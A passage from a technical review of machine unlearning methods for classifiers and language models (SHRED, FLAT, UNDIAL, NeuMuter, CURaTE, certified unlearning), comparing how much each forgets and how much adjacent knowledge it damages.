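In the example with two losses, $W_2$ is 5. The second phase replaces the average forget loss with an equal mixture of that average and $W_2^2$, and projects away from the gradient of the mixture.

In one experiment, a classifier had learned to sort the photographs in CIFAR-100 into 20 broad categories. Cheng and colleagues made it forget aquarium fish, one of five kinds in the "fish" category. The table gives accuracy on test images for their method and two earlier ones.

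| Model | Aquarium fish, % | Other fish, % | Everything else, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Two-phase method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

The model unlearned with DELETE has lost almost all ability to recognise other fish, but its average accuracy on retained images is still 78.9 per cent, about 6 points below the original model's. The average hides this damage because other fish make up only 4 of the 99 retained classes.

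The Wasserstein term also lowers accuracy on other fish. Without it, the two-phase method scored 87.0 per cent on them but recognised 14.3 per cent of aquarium fish again. The method did less well on a task with photographs of faces, where test accuracy on the forget set was still 25.5 per cent and accuracy on adjacent faces fell from 89.9 to 75.1 per cent. All these tests measure output suppression. A model retrained without aquarium fish would probably still recognise many of them as fish, having learned from the other four kinds.

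The two-phase method can protect adjacent examples only if the developer identifies them first. CIFAR-100's categories make this easy, but a language model's training text has no such labels. If Chang and Lee are right, a developer who labelled text by subject would miss some of the questions most at risk.

### Knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for damage after unlearning. They define a knowledge hole as a question that meets four conditions:

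1. It is valid and well formed.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. Information in the forget set does not answer it.

They looked for holes in two ways. To find holes in adjacent knowledge, they had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. For example, a text about mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. This step did not use the unlearned model.

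To find hidden failures, Ko and colleagues trained another language model by reinforcement learning to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. A judge model gave 10 points for a valid question with a gibberish answer, fewer points for better answers and none for an invalid question. The reward also included a bonus for variety. They kept only questions that the judge gave 10 points. For both kinds of question, they then used GPT-4o mini to remove those that were invalid or answerable from the forget set. They also removed near-duplicates from the hidden failures.

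Ko and colleagues tested four methods. GAKL is gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPOGD is NPO with descent on retained data. LLMU combines gradient ascent, descent on retained data and training on mismatched answers. For these three, they started from Mistral-7B and used 50 harmful examples as the forget set and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, as the retain set. For the fourth method, RMU, they used the published version of Zephyr-7B with hazardous biology knowledge removed. A judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and answers that scored 1 were typically incomplete or gibberish.

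| Method | Adjacent questions scoring 1, % | Hidden failures scoring 1, % | MMLU before and after, % | MT-Bench before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| GAKL | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 |

RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by about one point, but 45.7 per cent of its answers to adjacent questions received the lowest score, compared with none of the original model's. MMLU questions are multiple choice, with four options, whereas the adjacent questions require written answers. MT-Bench also requires written answers, and it did show damage for the other three methods.

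The 98.7 per cent was measured on the hidden failures, which Ko and colleagues selected because the unlearned model had already answered them with gibberish, so nearly all should fail again. It shows that such questions exist and that a search can find them, but not how often a user would meet one. The 45.7 per cent is closer to a failure rate over ordinary questions, since nobody selected those questions for failing, but it applies only to questions about keywords from biology papers. Filtering also left just 105 of the original 1,000, and may have let through some questions that the forget set does answer.

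The topics of the hidden failures differed by method. RMU's failures were mostly about viruses, vaccines and their treatment, so they were still close to the forget set. The other three methods' failures included questions about cooking, history and folklore. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here". Several of the failed prompts shown in the paper begin with "What's the best way to", which could also begin a request for harmful instructions. This similarity in wording may have contributed to the failures, but Ko and colleagues did not test this.

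LLMU did most of its damage to adjacent questions at the very end. Between steps 600 and 740, the share of harmful answers to the forget prompts fell from 4 per cent to zero, while the share of adjacent questions scoring 1 rose from 0.6 to 38.5 per cent. A developer willing to accept a few harmful answers could have avoided most of this loss by stopping at step 600, although the search found hidden failures even at step 400.

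*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in models that take images and text. The paper extracts general patterns from harmful answers, such as a list of steps, and asks models for the same patterns on harmless topics like cooking. After RMU, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 25.3 on MM-Vet, a general benchmark, slightly above its original 23.8. But the quality of its answers to the harmless requests fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. The test had no comparable harmless requests with unrelated patterns, so it does not show how much of the fall was due to the shared patterns.

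### Attempts to repair the holes

An obvious repair is to train the model on the holes that a search has found. Ko and colleagues tried this on the LLMU model in two separate attempts, first with ordinary gradient descent and then with a KL penalty, and afterwards ran a new search.

| Model | Harmful answers, % | Adjacent questions scoring 1, % | Known hidden failures scoring 1, % | Newly found failures scoring 1, % |
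|---|---|---|---|---|
| After descent | 10 | 0 | 10.6 | 65.5 |
| After KL repair | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15.0 |

The KL repair fixed the known holes but largely undid the unlearning. Ordinary descent brought back fewer harmful answers and left more holes.

Ko and colleagues also tried adding the hidden failures to the retain set and repeating the unlearning on the original model. The new retain set had 600 hidden failures, 100 adjacent questions and 117 questions from TruthfulQA. The resulting model gave no harmful answers, but 62 per cent of the 600 hidden failures still scored below 2, compared with 90 per cent before. They repeated the process twice more, each time with hidden failures from the latest model. The share of adjacent questions scoring 1 was 38.5 per cent at the start, then 8.1, 65.2 and 27.6 per cent after the three rounds, although the retain set included the same 100 adjacent questions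 each time.

Each new search found more hidden failures, and 87 to 95 per cent of them scored 1. Each search kept only the questions that failed, so these figures don't measure whether failures became rarer. But protecting the knowledge already found to be damaged left or created other failures. Some of the most affected data therefore can't be identified until after unlearning, and a retain set chosen beforehand can miss it.

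SPAR, a method from You and colleagues, tries to protect general patterns without listing the questions at risk. It takes the strongest directions in a reference model's activations, which it assumes represent general sentence structure, and shields them from the forget loss. It also trains the model to predict the ordinary words in forget examples, with the content words masked and the image blank. SPAR still uses a retain set, but it draws some of the patterns to protect from the forget examples.

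On LLaVA, SPAR restored answer quality to 7.07, and the model answered no harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, quality was also close to the original, but the model answered 80 per cent of harmful requests, up from 17 per cent. You et al. attribute the rise to the model's smaller activations, which make structure and content harder to separate, and to SPAR treating refusals as general patterns.

### Predicting damage before unlearning

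A developer might still be able to estimate which subjects are at risk. Su and colleagues trained predictors on their unlearning runs to estimate, for a forget set $F$ and another set of texts $E$,

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity of } E \text{ after} \,/\, \text{before})}{\log(\text{perplexity of } F \text{ after} \,/\, \text{before})}.$$

A value of 0 means no damage to $E$, and 1 means as much damage as to the forget set. In the Llama experiment with gradient ascent, the average rises in perplexity would give about 0.78 for the same subject and 0.52 for other subjects.

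Once trained, the predictors need no gradients and no unlearned model. They use 80 features, such as text length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). This distance was the strongest single feature, and a larger distance predicted less damage. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best predictor explained 82 per cent of the variation on subjects left out of its training, and 71 per cent on a tenth subject that Su and colleagues had kept aside throughout.

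It is less clear how well the predictors rank sets by risk. Su and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.93 for gradient ascent in one place, but 0.54 in a control experiment on Llama with the same kind of test. Even a reliable ranking would take a lot of computation to obtain for a new model, since each predictor was trained on 90 unlearning runs on one model with one method.

The predictor also estimates the average perplexity of a set of texts, which can hide complete failure on a few questions. Developers must supply the sets to be scored, so the predictor can help them decide which known subjects need more retained data. It would not reveal lost knowledge about edible mushrooms unless one of those sets covered mushrooms.

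## Methods that train on the forget set alone

A developer without retained data cannot list the knowledge that unlearning might damage, but the forget set itself contains things worth keeping. For example, a sentence about someone's birthday also contains ordinary grammar, and the original model's predictions for that sentence show how the model normally writes. Methods that train on the forget set alone use this kind of information to limit the damage, though they have no direct information about facts outside the forget set.

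### FLAT: a replacement answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data*, pair each forget question with a template answer, usually a version of "I don't know". Their method, FLAT, trains the model to prefer the template to the answer it should forget. Let $P_e$ be the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of the template, and $P_f$ the same average for the forgotten answer. The loss is

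$$-g^*(P_e) + f^*\big(g^*(P_f)\big).$$

The two functions come from an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. A standard result expresses the f-divergence between the template pairs and the forget pairs as the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_e[g] - \mathbb{E}_f[f^*(g)]$ over all functions $g$, where $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of the function that defines the divergence. Wang and colleagues use a fixed choice $g^*$ for each divergence and feed in the model's probabilities. Two of their four versions are

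$$\text{KL: } -P_e + e^{P_f - 1}, \qquad \text{total variation: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh P_f - \tanh P_e\big).$$

FLAT's loss is bounded, unlike the loss in gradient ascent, because both averages in it lie between 0 and 1. The gradient that lowers a forgotten token's probability also shrinks as that probability approaches zero.

The template gives the model something fluent to write, but the loss has no term for questions outside the forget set. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would score as well as one that refused only the forget questions. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating the divergence with a limited number of forget examples, but the bound does not cover retained knowledge.

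On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, FLAT kept overall utility at about 0.64, but nearly every method tested did about as well, including plain gradient ascent (0.63). The damage was clearer on retained authors, where word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.88 under the total variation version of FLAT, to 0.90 under plain ascent, and to 0.94 under ascent with a KL penalty on retained data. When Wang and colleagues replaced the templates in the KL version of FLAT with retained examples, overlap rose from 0.875 to 0.924 for retained authors and fell from 0.52 to 0.45 for forgotten authors, closer to the retrained model's 0.41. Most scores on real authors and world facts fell slightly, so retained data helped most with the knowledge nearest the forget set.

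The MUSE News test separates the methods more clearly. The table gives scores out of 100 on questions about the articles.

| Model | Uses retained data | Forget articles | Retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | – | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| FLAT, Jensen–Shannon | No | 36.2 | 38.5 |
| FLAT, total variation | No | 13.6 | 31.8 |
| FLAT, Pearson | No | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| FLAT, KL | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
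| Gradient difference | Yes | 27.5 | 6.7 |
| NPO with a retain term | Yes | 54.6 | 40.5 |

With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, FLAT comes close to the retrained model on the forget articles and keeps far more knowledge than gradient difference does. With two of the other divergences, it destroys all of the model's knowledge of the news, so limiting the loss evidently does not prevent severe damage. One of these two is KL, which Wang and colleagues describe as the most consistent choice.

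FLAT's results also vary between papers. In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the Pearson version on TOFU with OPT-2.7B and reported an overlap of 0.50 for retained authors, where Wang and colleagues had reported 0.71. Plain gradient ascent scored 0.64 in the same set of runs. Pang and colleagues say their own method needs only forget data and generated "normal" data, but on TOFU they take the normal data from the retain set.

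### UNDIAL: the model as its own teacher

A template replaces the whole answer. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, instead change the model's own prediction at each token and train the model to match the result. At each position in a forget text, the original model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. UNDIAL subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of the token that actually comes next, leaves the other logits alone, and converts them back into probabilities. If the original probability of that token was $p$, its target is

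$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{\gamma}}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the target probability is 0.31 for $\gamma = 3$ and 0.0004 for $\gamma = 10$. The other tokens share the freed probability in their original proportions, so the original model's second choice becomes the most likely token. These proportions provide UNDIAL's signal for what to keep. The targets stay fixed during training, so the model converges to them and the developer does not have to time the stop exactly.

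Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on text that GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, had memorised. With $\gamma = 10$, UNDIAL lowered the 125-million-parameter model's extraction score, which measures how much memorised text an attacker could extract, from 0.202 to 0.019. It also lowered MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human writing, from 0.72 to 0.45. NPO reached 0.038 on extraction, but its MAUVE score was only 0.03. UNDIAL avoided this collapse, but its text still got noticeably worse. Average accuracy on six question-answering tests did not reflect this decline and stayed at 0.50.

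Text quality probably drops in part because UNDIAL lowers the probability of every token in the text, including "of" and "the". Where grammar allows only one word, this trains the model to write a different one. Dong and colleagues therefore tried training only on nouns and named entities, which gave a better trade-off between preventing extraction and preserving text quality. Skipping the other words avoids directly damaging the model's predictions of them, but nothing in the loss protects those predictions when the weights change.

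Dong and colleagues report that UNDIAL achieves a better trade-off on MUSE News than methods that use the retain set. They took the baseline scores from the MUSE paper rather than rerunning the methods, and trained UNDIAL through small added matrices, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gain.

### NeuMuter: turning down a few neurons

Restricting what training can change is another way to limit the damage. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, freeze all the weights and give each feed-forward neuron a scale between 0 and 1, which multiplies its output. Their method, NeuMuter, trains only these scales, by minimising

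$$-L_f + \lambda L_n + \eta R.$$

The first term is gradient ascent on the forget set, and the last, $R$, keeps the number of affected neurons small. The middle term, $L_n$, determines what to keep. Hou and colleagues replace random words in each forget text using BERT, an older language model that fills in gaps, and $L_n$ penalises changes to the model's predictions on the altered text. BERT has presumably not learned the private details, so the new sentences should have the same grammar but different facts. Neurons that the model needs for both the original and the altered sentences then keep their full output.

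After training, NeuMuter turns down about 1 per cent of the feed-forward neurons and restores the rest to full strength. The ascent term is still unbounded, but scaling neurons by factors between 0 and 1 can only weaken them, so it can do less damage than changing every weight freely.

When Hou and colleagues used NeuMuter to remove 256 memorised texts from the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, average accuracy on classification tasks fell by about one point, to 49.0 per cent. On the 2.7-billion-parameter model, an early version of UNDIAL matched NeuMuter on classification but did worse on dialogue. The neurons that most affected memorisation were mostly in the later layers. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, masking the first ten layers reduced memorisation by 2 per cent, while masking the later ones reduced it by 55 per cent.

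The altered sentences closely resemble the same-form questions that protected neighbouring knowledge best in Chang and Lee's experiments. But their details are made up, so they can protect the model's general ability to state a birthday without protecting its knowledge of any particular person's birthday. Hou and colleagues did not test models larger than a few billion parameters, and they assume that memorised text sits mainly in the feed-forward layers.

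### How SHRED works

SHRED, the method of Hu and colleagues, combines UNDIAL's self-distillation with a rule for deciding which tokens to demote. It assumes that names, dates and other specific details are harder to predict than the words around them, even in a text the model has memorised. The details should therefore have the lowest probabilities in the text, and the model can keep its predictions for everything else. Training has four stages:

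1. **Run the original model on each forget text** and record its probability for every token. Leave out the question or opening words, where a low probability may only mean that the model has too little context.
2. **Choose the tokens to demote.** Sort the remaining positions by the probability of the actual token, and take the lowest share $P$, by default 50 per cent.
3. **Build a target for every position.** For a token to be demoted, set its probability to zero and share the rest among the other tokens in proportion. A stronger variant also removes the model's most likely alternatives, which together hold 90 per cent of the probability, so that paraphrases disappear too. Elsewhere, the target is the original prediction. To save memory, keep only the $K$ most likely tokens in each target.
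4. **Train a copy of the model to match the targets.**

If $q_t$ is the target at position $t$, $z'_t$ the new model's logits and $\mathcal{K}_t$ the tokens in the target, Hu and colleagues write the loss as

$$\sum_{x \in F}\,\sum_{t \in T} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t \,\big\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(z'_t \mid \mathcal{K}_t)\big),$$

where $T$ is the set of positions left after stage 1. Taken literally, this formula would not unlearn anything. The set $\mathcal{K}_t$ leaves out the demoted token, and the loss rescales the new model's probabilities over $\mathcal{K}_t$ alone, so the original model already matches every target and the loss starts at its minimum. The experiments clearly did change the models, so the code presumably includes the demoted token when it computes the new model's probabilities. The example below does the same.

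### One sentence, token by token

One TOFU question asks for a fictional author's birth date, and the answer to forget is "Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951." The probabilities in this example are invented, and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token. With $P$ at 50 per cent, SHRED demotes five of the ten tokens.

| Token | Original probability | Treatment | Loss at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
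| Rajeev | 0.93 | Demote | 2.66 |
| Majumdar | 0.99 | Keep | 0 |
| was | 0.96 | Demote | 3.22 |
| born | 0.98 | Keep | 0 |
| on | 0.99 | Keep | 0 |
| June | 0.80 | Demote | 1.61 |
| 9 | 0.85 | Demote | 1.90 |
| , | 0.995 | Keep | 0 |
| 1951 | 0.90 | Demote | 2.30 |
| . | 0.98 | Keep | 0 |

Suppose that after "born on" the original model assigns probability 0.80 to June, 0.10 to August, 0.06 to March and 0.04 to everything else. The target sets June to 0 and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1, which gives August 0.50, March 0.30 and everything else 0.20. Training therefore moves the model towards another plausible month. For a demoted token with probability $p$, the loss is $-\log(1-p)$, which falls to zero as the token becomes unlikely.

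SHRED also demotes the word "was", because it demotes a fixed share of tokens and the date in this sentence has only three. If a model has memorised a text so well that every token has a probability near 1, tiny differences in probability will decide the tokens' order, and SHRED may wrongly demote more words like "was".

At the other five positions, the loss is zero until the weights start to change. It then penalizes any update that would make "born" or "on" less likely in this context, much like a KL penalty on retained text. But these positions protect only what the forget texts contain, so they help the model keep writing sentences about birthdays without giving it any information about when retained authors were born.

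In the actual experiment, SHRED's model replied, "The celebrated Author was born on March 25, 1951." Hu and colleagues count this as forgotten, though the year is correct. The model may still have given the right year because training makes that year less likely only after the words "June 9", and here the model had written "March 25" instead.

SHRED also differs from gradient ascent in how much it lowers each token's logit. Ascent lowers it in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and SHRED's basic version in proportion to $p$. For a token that the model never learned, with a probability of 0.01, the factor is 0.99 under ascent and 0.01 under SHRED. This may help to explain a result in *Confess What You Know* (2026), which mixed memorised texts with unseen ones in a single forget set. Under gradient ascent, the unseen texts added little forgetting but caused most of the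 damage to retained data. SHRED should have little effect on unseen details, except in its stronger variant, which also removes the model's other predictions.

### Does SHRED beat methods that use a retain set?

Hu and colleagues report that SHRED offers a better trade-off between forgetting and utility than earlier methods on all four of their benchmarks. On TOFU, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the SHRED model has higher overall utility than the retrained model, but the components of that score are less favourable. The first three rows give the probability of the correct answer.

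| | Original | Retrained | Gradient difference | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained fictional authors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Real authors | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| World facts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Overall utility | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

After unlearning with SHRED, the model loses a quarter of its knowledge of the retained authors, the data closest to the forget set, but does better on real people and facts. Hu and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that fine-tuning on fictional authors had crowded out some of the model's earlier knowledge, and that unlearning some of those authors restored it. For example, the SHRED model correctly named the author of the novel *Train to Pakistan*, which both the original and the retrained model got wrong.

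If SHRED partly undoes the fine-tuning as a whole, that would also explain why the model loses knowledge of the retained authors along with the forgotten ones. This trade-off could suit a developer who wants to suppress outputs, but it moves the model away from the retrained one on both groups of authors. The effect may also be specific to TOFU, since there is no recent fine-tuning to undo when the forget set comes from pretraining.

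The total depends heavily on how one combines the sub-scores. Hu and colleagues report six, the three above and three for word overlap. A plain average of the six gives SHRED 0.61 and the retrained model 0.65, which reverses their ranking. The paper's main results table gives SHRED a utility of 0.637 on TOFU, not 0.66, perhaps because the figure comes from a different run.

On the MUSE benchmark, SHRED causes a similar loss of knowledge close to the forget set. It lowered the model's score on questions about retained news articles from 0.55 to 0.39, while the retrained model scored 0.55. On Books, it lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.52, which was still slightly better than the 0.51 of SimNPO, a method that used retained data and forgot less.

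On RWKU, where the task is to forget knowledge about real people, the results in the table contradict the claim of a better trade-off. All methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Uses retained data | Knowledge of forgotten people (lower is better) | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 80.1 | 63.5 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 8.1 | 24.5 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 9.2 | 28.0 |
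| RMU | Yes | 35.0 | 46.5 |
| NPO | Yes | 50.6 | 60.5 |
| Cross-entropy unlearning | Yes | 26.5 | 58.2 |
| SHRED | No | 27.7 | 56.5 |

Cross-entropy unlearning with a retain set beats SHRED by only one or two points on both measures, so SHRED does well for a method without retained data. But the utility score combines general tests such as MMLU and leaves out RWKU's questions about closely related people, where the TOFU and MUSE results suggest SHRED would do worst.

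The fourth benchmark, Hubble, uses 8-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on text that includes the forget set. On its set of facts about people and things, SHRED nearly matched the retrained model, while most methods that use retained data barely forgot anything. On its set of books, SHRED and plain gradient ascent scored the same on both forgetting and utility. The only utility test was MMLU, so Hubble did not measure the effect on adjacent knowledge.

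### How much the retained data adds

In the RWKU results, gradient difference differs from gradient ascent mainly in using retained data. Adding that data raised utility from 24.5 to only 28.0, which is less than a tenth of the utility lost to gradient ascent. SHRED reached 56.5 without retained data. On this benchmark, changing the forget loss preserved far more utility than adding a retain term to gradient ascent.

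The table has no such pair for NPO or cross-entropy unlearning, but Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report one for NPO in *Replay What Matters*, on RWKU with the same base model. Their retain score covers questions about people related to the people to be forgotten.

| Method | Retained data | Knowledge of forgotten people | Knowledge of related people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 76.9 | 87.6 |
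| Gradient ascent | None | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| | Descent | 68.8 | 81.4 |
| | KL penalty | 66.1 | 75.5 |
| NPO | None | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| | Descent | 46.3 | 76.5 |
| | KL penalty | 45.4 | 77.6 |

Adding retained data raised scores for related people by at most 2.5 points, and the KL penalty made gradient ascent worse. With NPO, the models that kept more knowledge of related people also forgot less of what they were meant to forget, so some of the gain may reflect weaker unlearning. Retained data improved the quality of answers about forgotten people much more. A combined score for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness rose from 34.0 under plain NPO to more than 71 with either retain term.

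Gradient ascent barely affected the model in these runs, but it wiped out most of the model's abilities in Hu and colleagues' runs. Both used the same benchmark and base model, so the settings and training data probably explain the difference. A comparison between a forget-only method and one with retained data can therefore favor either method, depending on how strongly each one changes the model.

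A developer may need little retained text to protect general ability. *RA$^2$* (2026), which introduces a method that trains on retained text, cut its retain set from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. MMLU was 56.6 per cent with 500 passages, 52.9 with 250 and 56.0 with 25, so it did not decline steadily. Scores on adjacent knowledge moved in both directions. If 25 public passages are enough for MMLU, a good MMLU score without any retained data is a modest achievement, and preserving adjacent knowledge is the harder test for a forget-only method.

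### Choosing the settings

SHRED still relies on retain-set scores to choose its settings. Hu and colleagues tried five values of $P$, six batch sizes and three learning rates, and got the best results on TOFU by demoting 50 to 75 per cent of the tokens. Demoting all of them, which is close to UNDIAL, was worse. Smaller batches kept utility more stable, and training small added matrices instead of all the weights lowered utility by about 8 points.

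FLAT is riskier for a developer who has to rely on published settings, because its scores on retained news articles ranged from 0 to 38.5 across its four divergences. Almost any prompt would reveal a complete collapse, but to choose between total variation (31.8) and Jensen–Shannon (38.5), the developer would need questions about articles that the model should still know.

UNDIAL is easier to use in this respect because training remained stable when Dong and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold and $\gamma$ from 2 to 16. Larger values of $\gamma$ still moved the model further from the reference model on retained data, so a developer has to choose how much damage to accept without being able to measure all of it.

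### Forgetting a text and forgetting a subject

SHRED can demote a detail only if it appears in the forget set. This is a serious limitation on WMDP, where the aim is to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge and the forget set does not mention every concept in the questions. Hu and colleagues searched the forget set for long words from each correct answer. They found a match for 92.9 per cent of the biology questions but only 46.1 per cent of the cybersecurity questions.

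Many of those matches were accidental. For example, the word "special" in an answer about passwords matched "specially" in a document about attacks on a phone's graphics memory. Hu and colleagues examined five matches by hand, and only one involved related knowledge. They estimate that the texts could teach the answers to roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the cybersecurity questions, but five examples are too few for a reliable estimate, and one-fifth of 46 per cent is about 9 per cent.

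SHRED lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by only about 3 to 5 points before general ability collapsed, and Hu and colleagues regard WMDP as outside SHRED's intended scope. RMU achieves much larger reductions because it disrupts the model's activations on the whole subject, including knowledge that is not in the forget texts. This makes RMU more useful for removing a hazardous capability, but also more dependent on retained data to limit the damage.

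### CURaTE: leaving the weights alone

The surest way to avoid damaging shared weights is not to change them. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, put a filter in front of the model. It compares each question with a stored list of forget requests and returns a refusal if any of them is close enough. In symbols, a question $x$ gets a refusal when

$$\max_i\, \cos\big(U(x),\, U(f_i)\big) \ge \delta,$$

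where $f_i$ are the forget requests, $U$ is a small model that turns a sentence into an embedding, and $\delta$ is a threshold.

Before deployment, Bae and colleagues train $U$ on pairs of general-knowledge questions. It learns to place paraphrases close together, and to separate questions that have similar wording but different meanings. These look-alike pairs mark where forgetting should stop, as adjacent examples in a retain set would, although they come from an unrelated public dataset. When Bae and colleagues replaced them with unrelated questions, the share of refusals that were correct fell from 90 to 58 per cent.

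On RETURN, a benchmark of questions about real people, CURaTE took 0.04 seconds on average to add the requests of three people, compared with about three minutes for gradient ascent. Damage to the weights also does not accumulate over successive requests. After three rounds of requests on TOFU, CURaTE's answers about retained authors had a word overlap of 0.961 with the correct answers, against 0.973 for the unchanged model. Its scores on real authors and world facts did not change. Gradient difference, which trains on retained data, scored zero on all three sets of questions.

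CURaTE can still refuse harmless questions by mistake. On TruthfulQA, where the forget requests were questions about common misconceptions, Bae and colleagues wrote new questions that looked similar but had different meanings. The score on these fell from 0.70 to 0.59. Across their four benchmarks, the filter also missed about 7 per cent of the questions it should have refused. With a lower threshold, it would catch more of them but also refuse more harmless questions.

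CURaTE avoids damaging shared parameters because it leaves the knowledge in the model. It can suppress outputs, but the underlying model is no closer to one retrained without the forget set. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter, so CURaTE offers no protection for an open-weight release. Even behind a company's interface, the filter checks only the question, so an innocent-looking prompt could still lead the model to reveal a fact from the forget set. Bae and colleagues tested paraphrases but not deliberate attempts to bypass the filter, and they did not test the thousands or millions of requests that a large service might receive.

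## Substitutes for the missing retain set

A developer who lacks the training data can often find or make something that resembles it, such as public text, images generated from the model, or questions written by another language model. How well a substitute protects the model's other capabilities depends on what it shares with the missing data. Almost any English text will help a model stay fluent, but few texts mention the facts nearest the forget set.

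### Surrogate data with a guarantee

Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proof of the inequalities with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ that limit how far the unlearned model's distribution can differ from the retrained model's. The usual approach is to take one Newton step towards the retrained weights, prove that the remaining error is at most $\Delta$, and add enough random noise to hide an error of that size. Basaran and colleagues extended this to a developer who has the forget set and some surrogate data, and knows the size of the original dataset.

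Only the curvature in the Newton step depends on retained data. Let $H_S$ and $H_F$ be the matrices of second derivatives of the average loss on the surrogate data and the forget set, at the original weights $\theta$. With $n$ original examples and $m$ to forget, the estimated retain curvature and the update are

$$\hat{H}_R = \frac{nH_S - mH_F}{n-m}, \qquad \hat{\theta} = \theta + \frac{m}{n-m}\,\hat{H}_R^{-1}\,\nabla L_F.$$

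The estimate treats the surrogate data as if it were the whole training set and subtracts the forget set's share. The last step adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

The guarantee compares the result with a retrained model that has had the same amount of noise added to it. If there are $n_1$ source examples and $n_2$ surrogate examples, the error bound is

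$$\Delta = \frac{2\gamma L m^2}{\alpha^3 n_1^2} + \|\nabla L_F\|\,\frac{m\beta(n_1-n_2) + 2m\beta n_2\,\mathrm{TV}}{(n_1\alpha - m\beta)(n_2\alpha - m\beta)}.$$

$L$ limits the slope of the loss, $\beta$ (smoothness) and $\alpha$ (strong convexity) are upper and lower limits on its curvature in every direction, and $\gamma$ limits how quickly the curvature changes as the weights change. TV, the total variation distance between the source and surrogate distributions, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and ranges from 0 to 1.

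The term with $\gamma$ is the error a Newton step makes even with the real data, because the loss is not exactly quadratic. Everything after it comes from using the wrong curvature. The average curvature of the two distributions can differ by at most $2\beta\,\mathrm{TV}$, and $n_1 - n_2$ allows for a surrogate dataset smaller than the original. Subtracting the forget set's share leaves a total curvature of at least $n\alpha - m\beta$ in every direction. If this is small, its inverse is large, and so is the possible error.

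Suppose the source and surrogate datasets both have 10,000 examples, the developer removes 100, $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The Newton error is then $0.2\gamma L$, and $n\alpha - m\beta$ is 900, so the surrogate adds

$$\frac{2 \times 100 \times 10{,}000}{900^2}\,\mathrm{TV}\,\|\nabla L_F\| \approx 2.47\,\mathrm{TV}\,\|\nabla L_F\|.$$

With a distance of 0.1, a forget gradient of length 1 and $\gamma = L = 1$, the total is about 0.45, and the surrogate accounts for a little over half of it.

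Before noise is added, this bound protects adjacent knowledge as much as everything else, since no example's loss can differ from its loss under the retrained model by more than $L\Delta$. But the noise can be far larger than the error it hides. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, its standard deviation is about 2.2 per weight. In a linear classifier with 512 features and ten classes, the noise vector therefore has a length of about 155, while the error is at most 0.45.

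### Limits of the guarantee

The proof requires $n\alpha$ to exceed $m\beta$, so the forget set's share of the data must be below $\alpha/\beta$, or 10 per cent in the example. A language model's loss has directions with zero or negative curvature, so no positive $\alpha$ exists and the proof doesn't apply to a forget set of any size. A penalty on large weights adds curvature in every direction, but it would have to outweigh the most negative curvature anywhere to make the loss strongly convex. A model trained under such a penalty would probably learn very little.

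A developer without the source data also cannot measure its distance from the surrogate. Basaran and colleagues estimate it from the model:

1. Train a second classifier on the surrogate data, and compare its predictions with the original classifier's.
2. Generate inputs from the original classifier, treating an input as common if the classifier's scores for it are high.
3. Train another network to estimate the KL divergence between the surrogate inputs and the generated ones.
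4. Add the two differences to get a total KL divergence, and use the fact that TV is at most $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$.

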